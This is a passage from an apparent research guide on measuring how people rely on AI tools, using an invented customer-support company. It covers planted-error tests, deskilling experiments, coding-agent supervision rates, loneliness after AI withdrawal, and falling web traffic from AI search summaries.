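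The testers worked in a practice environment and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to promote a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The test design is still just as useful to copy.

Once a week, the invented company could add a mistake to one of each agent's drafts, copying mistakes the tool has made before, such as a refund calculated from the wrong price. If the agent presses "send" without fixing the mistake, the system holds the reply, points out the error and lets the agent correct it. With 150 agents using the tool (the other 50 are in the holdout group), this gives 150 tests a week, enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of errors that agents miss.

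Planting errors means deceiving staff, so the company owes them some protection:

- It should tell agents in advance that tests will happen, though not when.
- It should report only team totals, as with the acceptance rate.
- It should leave out urgent tickets and any ticket where a delay could hurt the customer.
- It should test the hold thoroughly first, because a failure would send a customer a deliberate mistake.

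Agents who have been warned about the tests will probably check more carefully than usual, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one. The tests should also be rare, because agents would rightly stop trusting the tool if one draft in ten contained a planted error.

Planted errors can only cover the kinds of mistakes a company already knows about. To find others, the company can make its weekly audit blind by mixing sent drafts with replies that agents wrote alone and not telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers can over-rely too, so they should write down their own answer to the customer's message before reading the reply. Adding a sample of discarded drafts reveals under-reliance, because agents will have discarded some drafts that were right.

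Usage logs are easier to collect, but they support weaker conclusions. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the reply the agent sent, usually as a share of the text's length. Correcting a refund from $40 to $45 in a 600-character draft changes one character, or about 0.2%, while a friendlier greeting might change 10%. The company should therefore track edits to amounts, dates and promises separately.

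Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people click on sources, since someone who relies heavily on an AI and rarely verifies its answers may be over-relying even if other measures look fine. Time spent on a draft is a similar sign. Four seconds is too short to read a 200-word draft properly, but a draft may stay open for ten minutes only because the agent stepped away. These signs are useful as early warnings, and a planted-error test can then show whether people are over-relying.

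The company can combine the logs with the blind review by comparing how often drafts are right with how often agents send them.

| Type of ticket (invented figures) | Drafts that are right | Drafts sent unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | 98% | 93% |
| Ordinary returns | 92% | 92% |
| Billing | 80% | 91% |
| Faulty products | 60% | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of correct drafts falls by 38 percentage points, but the share that agents send falls by only 3. Agents treat all drafts almost alike. For faulty products, at least 30 of every 90 drafts they send must be wrong, even if they send every correct one.

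Matching percentages don't prove good judgement, though. Agents who discarded 8% of drafts at random would produce the same figures as those in the row for ordinary returns. Planting errors in drafts for each type of ticket would show whether agents can tell bad drafts from good ones.

### Why surveys don't measure reliance

Asking agents whether they rely on the drafts would be much easier, but their answers may not closely match their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the advice they followed was correct.

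Trust ratings can also stay flat while behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised relative AI reliance by nine percentage points, while average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Satisfaction ratings have a more basic problem, because people who accept a wrong answer usually don't know it's wrong and so have no reason to be dissatisfied.

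Surveys are more useful for finding out why people rely on a tool. After an agent misses a planted error, the company can ask whether she was in a hurry, didn't know the rule, or assumed someone had already checked the amount. Each reason calls for a different remedy (see the section on monitoring).

### Chat and open-ended tasks

Most of this research comes from settings unlike a modern AI product. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people mostly chose between fixed answers, one of which was right. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople, usually workers recruited online, and seven simulated the AI. The review found that researchers had hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, or to study how reliance changes over time.

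It is unclear how to apply the two-step test to a conversation. Suppose an agent asks the tool why a customer might have been charged twice, and it suggests an expired card. She asks five more questions about cards and then writes the reply herself. The edit distance is large and there was no answer to accept or reject, but the tool's first suggestion determined what she asked and wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking such influence from turn to turn. The company could collect conversations in which the tool's first suggestion was wrong and count how many agents were still following it at the end.

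Making people answer first could also change their behaviour, because an agent who has committed to an answer may think harder about the tool's answer. In one experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and there was no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean equally good judgement.

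Long answers are also harder to score because they can be partly right. A draft may state the correct refund but the wrong deadline. The company can score each claim separately and check which ones the agent kept. This works for amounts and dates but not for the tone of an apology.

Some questions have no right answer to compare with, a point *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes about personal and moral advice. The paper also cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. A test that counts only right and wrong conclusions would miss this.

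Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance in such cases by its results: a person over-relies if they use the AI and don't get the outcome they wanted, and under-relies if they fail without the AI when using it would have brought success. This focuses on what matters, but it can't settle individual cases. A customer may write again because a courier lost the parcel, even if the agent checked the draft carefully, and a careless agent may get a good result by luck. A team would have to wait until the results of the advice are known, then compare the outcomes of many similar cases, some with the AI and some without.

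### Reliance on coding agents

Coding agents carry out a programming task in many steps, so their users make few separate decisions to accept or reject the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the AI. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

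Skilled users often delegated more. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and experts' sessions also succeeded more often. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the code. A team that treated long unsupervised runs as a sign of over-reliance would mostly flag its most capable users.

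People also supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the AI's steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

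That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. They may also reflect who stays, since people who dislike giving up control might leave long before their 750th session.

Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. But careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all the commands were harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so they don't accept everything they see. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else.

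A team that counts steps can still apply the logic of Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures by estimating the share of harmful steps that people stop and the share of sound steps that they let through. To estimate both, the team can have an expert review a sample of finished runs, mark each point where a careful person would have stepped in, and record whether the user did so and how many steps later. The delay matters because a late interruption may be useless if the coding agent has already deleted the files.

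### Whether better models make the problem disappear

If AI rarely made mistakes, people would have few wrong answers to accept, but they might also check less. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It is stronger when people know little about a task, and Raees and Papangelis report that it also depends on the stakes. People are less likely to accept a wrong answer when it could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are only classifying the mood of a tweet.

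The number of errors that reach customers equals the number the tool makes times the share that agents miss. The first row of the table shows the invented company before it set an acceptance target.

| Invented figures per week | Wrong drafts | Share that agents miss | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Slightly better model, less checking | 500 | 50% | 250 |
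| Much better model, less checking | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Much better model, no checking | 200 | 100% | 200 |

A modest improvement in the model can lead to more errors reaching customers if agents become too lax about checking. With a fivefold improvement, customers receive no more errors than before, even if agents check nothing. So the objection is right about the number of errors once models improve enough.

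Some evidence suggests that people relax. In Anthropic's planted-error test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A long run of harmless requests seems to make people less attentive. However, the test didn't compare better models with worse ones, and the people who had seen 50 requests may have worked differently from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable model's mistakes are harder to spot because its output is more convincing. This is reasonable, but they don't measure the effect.

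Some loss of vigilance is also sensible. If checking a refund takes one minute and correcting a wrong one takes 54 minutes, a check that catches every error saves time only when more than one refund in 54 is wrong, or about 1.9%. Below that rate, an agent who stops checking saves the company time. But a rare error can be very expensive, such as a refund of $40,000 instead of $40, so the company should keep checking large refunds long after it stops checking others.

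A typical error may also do more damage, because people give better models more valuable work. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, the estimated value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. If the invented company eventually lets its tool pay refunds automatically, an error that once took up 54 minutes of an agent's time could also lose the company the refunded money.

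Rare errors are also harder to study. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, a test of 200 ordinary tickets will contain about four wrong answers, and agents will have known the right answer to only some of those. That is too few to estimate relative self-reliance, so the company would have to add wrong answers deliberately.

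## Measuring loss of skill and persistence

Tests of over-reliance show whether a support agent catches a wrong draft, but not whether she could have answered the customer without the draft. She can send the same good reply whether she already knew the refund rule, learned it from the draft or still doesn't know it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading assisted results can be. In the experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then with most of them able to buy help from an AI, then alone again. Results from the middle phase overestimated later unaided speed by about 6% among people who had used the help and underestimated it by about 4% among those who hadn't.

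### The removal test

A removal test measures what people can do once the AI is gone. A full version has five parts:

1. Test everyone without the AI.
2. Give the AI to a random half, while the others do the same work without it.
3. Take the AI away and test everyone at once.
4. Test everyone again after a delay, because a loss may only reflect disruption and a gain may fade.
5. Include new kinds of problem as well as familiar ones, which people may answer from memory.

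Suppose new agents at the invented company get 50% of test tickets right when they start. Three months later, those with the drafting tool get 60% right without it, and those who never had it get 68%. The tool's effect is

(60 − 50) − (68 − 50) = −8 points.

The agents with the tool have improved, but they have learned less than they would have without it. With no comparison group, the company would have credited the tool with a 10-point gain.

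Someone should supervise the test. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from an online maths platform to compare problems that AI solves easily with problems it doesn't. After ChatGPT's release, students did relatively worse on the AI-solvable problems in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests they did relatively better, and the odds of a right answer rose by 85%, probably because students used AI during those tests.

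Both groups also need to take the same test. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, used existing records from 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments done with AI available than in supervised exams. The gap is weak evidence about AI's effects because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

### Experiments that found worse unaided performance

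*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some practised with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

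| Experiment | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, so more of the weak participants remained in the AI group.

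In the corrected version, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on unaided performance.

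The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions, so those with the assistant had probably missed some practice or lost some motivation. The researchers tested them only right after taking the assistant away and paid them the same regardless of their scores, so the effect might disappear by the next day or when something is at stake.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. A random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the other group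 learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

In a larger trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice, as Fan reports. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A third group, who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, did not do detectably worse in the exam (the section on monitoring returns to hints as a remedy).

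Few researchers have waited long before testing. Fan describes one experiment, by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who hadn't.

### Experiments that found gains

The opposite result is just as well supported. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. In a supervised test without AI straight afterwards, the control group got 56.3% of questions right, and access to AI raised this by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). A week later the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), and the AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat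 better.

Both results need some caution. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the gain measured then could still be due to chance (p = 0.068). Still, the finding fits with other research. Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, although many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors.

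*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina did a task much like a support agent's. They read several sources of information and wrote an email that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Those with AI wrote much better emails. When they later had to explain the cause of the problem without AI, they did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better. The follow-up questions were about the same case, so they tested how well people understood it, not whether they could solve a new one.

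Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, the closest real case to the invented company. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of this gain during system outages, which suggests that they had learned from the assistant's suggestions. This evidence comes from one company, and the randomised trial at Alibaba doesn't add a second case because Ni and colleagues left long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

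Differences in people's reasons to learn may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes, which most students used in full, and correct test answers earned tickets in a prize draw. The AI users spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told their developers to finish as fast as they could. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy AI users did much better in the unaided follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the task.

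None of these experiments varied the incentive to learn, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, a company that judges its agents by tickets per hour should expect results closer to Shen and Tamkin's.

### What researchers assigned and what people chose

Except for the study of support agents, these experiments all assigned access to AI at random. They mostly let participants decide how to use it, and many of the most striking results concern those choices.

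In the corrected fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for answers may not have caused this gap. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, who had no assistant. Both groups had practised without help, so the 12-point gap between them probably reflects differences between the people, even though the short test at the start had not revealed any.

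Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people kept thinking about the code, for example by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores were between 65% and 86%. Average scores for the other three were between 24% and 39%. The six groups had 26 people in total, so each average comes from about four people, and the groups may have differed from the start.

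Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but a week later this advantage had vanished. Only 9% of AI users, or roughly seven people, had ChatGPT write for them.

Better evidence comes from experiments that assign how people use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered randomly chosen learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear benefit. So how people use AI probably matters, but less than the comparisons between self-chosen groups suggest.

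### Whether experienced people lose skills

Most of these experiments involved people who were still learning. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point them out. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

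This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The result is harder to dismiss because the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. But an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) points out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

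*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a removal test. In Norway, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
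|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's results from before AI to after it. But the study had no separate control group, and the less experienced doctors were also gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is still within the margin of error. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

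Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A company can check this by testing agents again after a week or two without the tool.

### Using a skill and forming one

Fan argues that much of the debate confuses using AI to apply a skill a person already has with using it while still forming that skill. The same person can do both, like an experienced programmer who picks up an unfamiliar library.

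Usage logs can't show whether an AI tool saved a skilled person time or kept a new one from learning. Suppose two support agents each ask the tool to draft a reply about a late refund, change one sentence and send it. One has handled refunds for ten years and saves six minutes. The other joined last month and misses a chance to learn the refund rule. The log records the same success for both. More entries like these would not help, because the company has no record of what either agent can do without the tool.

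Productivity figures have the same gap. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, described by Riva and colleagues, an AI drafting tool improved junior lawyers' work more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who hadn't, but the juniors showed no average gain. A firm that measured only assisted drafts would have concluded that its juniors were benefiting most.

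People's own impressions of what they know can't replace a test. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI access scored higher than the control group but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher.

### When a lost skill matters

A team can't protect every skill, and shouldn't try to. A skill is safe to lose if people don't need it to check the AI's work, they wouldn't need it in an outage, and nothing else depends on it.

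| Skill (invented support tool) | Needed to check drafts? | Needed in an outage? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a refund | Yes | Yes | Tests it every quarter |
| Noticing that a complaint is really a product fault | Yes | Yes | Tests it every quarter |
| Finding the standard wording for a delivery delay | No | Yes | Keeps a printed list |
| Writing a polite opening line | No | Hardly | Lets it fade |

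Shen and Tamkin divide programming skills in a similar way. Supervising an AI that writes code requires reading code, finding errors and understanding the underlying concepts, but remembering the exact form of a command matters less. Their quiz therefore didn't ask anyone to write code.

Checking can become harder as tools improve. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies an old observation from automation research that human operators may become more important as automatic systems become more advanced. Automation often makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. At the invented company, agents who no longer work through simple refunds would get less practice for handling the complicated ones that the tool gets wrong.

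Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need for algebra. Similarly, an agent who never learns the refund rules can't later become one of the experienced agents who audit the drafts.

Short outages may do little harm, though outages are often the first worry people mention. Suppose the tool fails for two days a year, during which the 150 agents who use it would handle 3,000 tickets. If their solved rate were 66% instead of 70%, as in the invented withdrawal experiment, 120 more customers would write again, and answering them would take about 30 hours of staff time. The remedy in the company's register, one morning a week without drafts, would take about 37 hours every week, because the tool saves each agent roughly two and a half hours a week.

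The case for practice therefore depends mainly on checking. If a wrong refund takes 54 minutes to put right, the weekly morning saves as much staff time as it takes only if it prevents about 42 wrong refunds a week. If the tool improves enough to make fewer than 42 such mistakes a week in total, practice can't save that much time. The company might still want practice as protection against rare, very expensive errors, or against a supplier withdrawing the model for months.

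### A quarterly check for the support agents

The invented company can test unassisted performance in one supervised hour per agent each quarter. After a warm-up ticket that doesn't count, each agent works through ten old tickets without a drafting tool or chatbot. Six are familiar kinds of ticket, and the other four combine rules in new ways, as when a customer paid partly with a gift card and returned half the order. Agents write down only their decision and the reason for it, which takes about five minutes per ticket.

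Agents can also hand off a ticket to a colleague, as they can at work. The company should report handoffs separately from wrong answers, because handing off a difficult refund is better than guessing. If agents with the tool start handing off tickets that they used to solve, they may be losing persistence, knowledge or confidence, and a team leader can ask them which.

The test should record time as well as accuracy. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people randomly given cheap access to AI were as accurate as the others afterwards, but they took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had access.

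The first round takes place before launch. The company should prepare several sets of tickets and assign them at random in each round, so that a hard set doesn't look like a loss of skill. It should also compare the 150 agents who use the tool with the 50 in the holdout group. The register's threshold is a score 10 points below the pre-launch level, but a change in the refund rules could lower everyone's score by that much. A better trigger is a 10-point drop since launch in the tool users' scores relative to the holdout group's.

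With ten tickets each, agents' scores will vary by about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation), mostly through chance. The standard error of the difference between the groups in one round is

15 × √(1/150 + 1/50) ≈ 2.4 points,

so the company can reliably detect a gap of about 7 points. A single agent's score is far too noisy to judge her by, and Riva and colleagues recommend using such tests to monitor the organisation rather than to screen individuals.

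New agents need a separate analysis because they are still learning the skill, and a stable average among veterans could hide their results. If 50 people join in a year and a quarter of them enter the holdout at random, the company can reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more between new agents with and without the tool. It could detect a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's 17 points, but not a difference half that size.

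The check uses 800 hours a year across all 200 agents, or about 4% of the time the tool saves. The company can reduce this by testing a random half of the experienced agents each quarter while still testing every new one. It can also get some evidence without extra testing by comparing the solved rates of the tool's users and the holdout group while the tool is down.

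## Measuring displaced behaviour and work moved to others

A usage log starts when someone opens the feature, so it doesn't show how that person did the task before. If a support agent reads the refund rule in an AI-generated draft instead of asking a colleague, no system records that the conversation didn't happen. A team can detect such changes only if it identifies the old ways of doing the task and counts how often people use them before the feature launches.

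### Finding what people stopped doing

The invented company can start by asking ten agents how they dealt with their last five tickets. From their answers, it can list the ways agents already find a reply, such as opening the refund rules, asking a colleague or copying an earlier reply. Some of these already leave a record. Agents can tally the others for two weeks before launch and again three months later. The holdout group keeps the same tally, so the effect of a quiet season or a new help page appears in both groups' counts.

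| Times per 100 tickets, three months after launch (invented figures) | Holdout group | Agents with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Open the refund rules | 40 | 22 |
| Copy an earlier reply | 30 | 8 |
| Ask a colleague | 15 | 9 |
| Report a product fault | 4 | 2 |
| Have a team leader check the reply | 3 | 15 |

Agents with drafts less often open the rules, copy earlier replies or ask colleagues. This is substitution, because the draft meets a need they used to meet in other ways. The extra checks by team leaders are work shifted to someone else, and a log of the agents' own time would not record them.

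Fault reports have halved, although a draft doesn't replace a fault report. The holdout group handles the same kinds of ticket and still reports four faults per 100 tickets, so the product hasn't improved. The company should therefore use the remedy in its register and add a "report a fault" button to each draft.

New demand is harder to detect. If replies come faster, customers may write about small problems they once put up with. Comparing the two groups of agents can't reveal this, because the same customer may reach an agent with drafts on Monday and one without on Thursday. The company would have to send each customer to the same group for several months, then compare messages per customer between the groups. Suppose the tool cuts the time per ticket by 7% and customers send 5% more tickets. Total working time falls by only about 2%, since 0.93 × 1.05 is about 0.98. The tool may still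 be a success, because some of those small problems were worth solving.

### Social contact and emotional dependence

An agent who handles 50 tickets a week and consults colleagues on six fewer of every 100 has three fewer conversations with them each week. Some experimental evidence now suggests that losing even small exchanges like these makes people lonelier.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, with the length assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

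Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This small effect would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations). The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Mood, general well-being and working hours didn't change detectably.

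The participants' accounts suggest how this might have happened. In about 8% of the answers from the fourteen-day group, participants described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In another 9%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But in 42%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

All of the social measures are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or fourteen. People who expect abstinence to be good for them may report that it was. For example, two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

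Only 74% of the one-day group also completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout. They had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so a repeat could easily find an effect smaller than 0.10, or none.

Even if the effect is real, giving up AI is not the reverse of adopting it, because people in any withdrawal experiment lose a tool they have built their routines around. Someone who suddenly can't ask ChatGPT may phone a friend, whereas someone who never had it would have used a search engine. Participants also continued to report less loneliness for at least two weeks after they could use AI again, perhaps because they had revived friendships or because taking part in the study changed how they answered.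 They were all willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excludes the people who depend on it most.

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead gave all 981 participants a chatbot, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke to it and the kinds of topic they discussed. This allows comparisons between kinds of chatbot use, but not between using a chatbot and not using one. The heaviest users, who had the worst social outcomes, were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning roughly that losing it would distress them more. Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that loneliness leads to heavy use rather than the reverse. If heavy daily use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but they didn't. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

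Other studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. In the three-week study of sycophantic AI, people became slightly less satisfied with their social lives but spent just as much time with others. Zhao and colleagues also cite De Freitas and colleagues (2026), who found that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that sustained use predicts lower well-being through less human contact. Both findings could be true if a chatbot relieves loneliness in the short term but gradually replaces time with friends.

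A team whose product people use for hours a day should do its own test of whether an AI feature displaces conversation with other people, starting with new users. It can give the feature to a random half of new users and ask both halves, on a few random days each month, how many people they talked to the day before. People can answer that more accurately than a general question about whether AI has affected their relationships.

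### Clicks, questions and visits on the web

Displacement can also affect people who never use the feature. Google often places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results, and the websites that supplied the information may lose visitors.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affect clicks on ordinary links, using a browser extension that hid the summaries from a random group of users for two weeks. The experiment had 1,065 participants, including a third group sent to Google's chatbot-style search. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary links when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. (In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put it at 39.8%.) Across all searches, that is about ten fewer clicks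 per 100. People who saw summaries didn't search more often to compensate, and they didn't rate their searches any better.

This is the strongest evidence on web traffic because only the summaries differed between the groups. But it covers only American users of one desktop browser and leaves out people who have stopped searching and ask a chatbot instead.

Other designs rely on disputable comparisons. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked 900 people for a month and found that they clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google decides which searches get a summary, so part of that gap may be due to differences in what people asked. Totals are even weaker evidence. According to UCLA Anderson Review, up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to another website in early 2026,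 but people were finding football scores and opening hours on the results page long before it had AI summaries.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later. They compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles:

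| Average monthly visits from search engines, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

German articles, which had no summaries, also lost readers. Dividing the English change by the German one gives 0.843/0.892, or 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5% relative to German ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a 15.7% loss to the summaries, almost three times as much. The comparison with French gave a relative loss of 4.8%.

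Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. However, if anything else reduced only English traffic that year, the method would wrongly attribute that drop to the summaries. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

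Wikipedia's total readership has fallen further, but the causes are less clear. Pew Research Center reports that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to generative AI and search summaries. *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that the Foundation calculated this after discovering that bots had been passing as people. The figure therefore depends on how well the Foundation can now distinguish bots from people.

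*Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) covers a longer period and found that views of core articles in eight languages had fallen 26% since 2016–2019. Villa suspects that language models are the biggest cause, but also names social media, apps and changes to Google. Views fell least in English, even though its readers have some of the best AI models. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, argues that AI sped up a decline caused by young people scrolling rather than searching.

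The steepest fall is at Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions for others to answer. PPC Land reports 1,442 new questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. AI can't explain all of this. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points out that the decline began years before ChatGPT and that a moderators' strike in 2023 also disrupted the site.

The kinds of question that disappeared are better evidence of AI's role. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions about Python fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on popular topics, where language models had the most material to learn from. A strike or an unfriendly atmosphere wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

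However, the number of advanced questions has also fallen. Stack Overflow received about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 200,000 to fewer than 60,000. A team that tracked only the share of advanced questions would have reported an increase.

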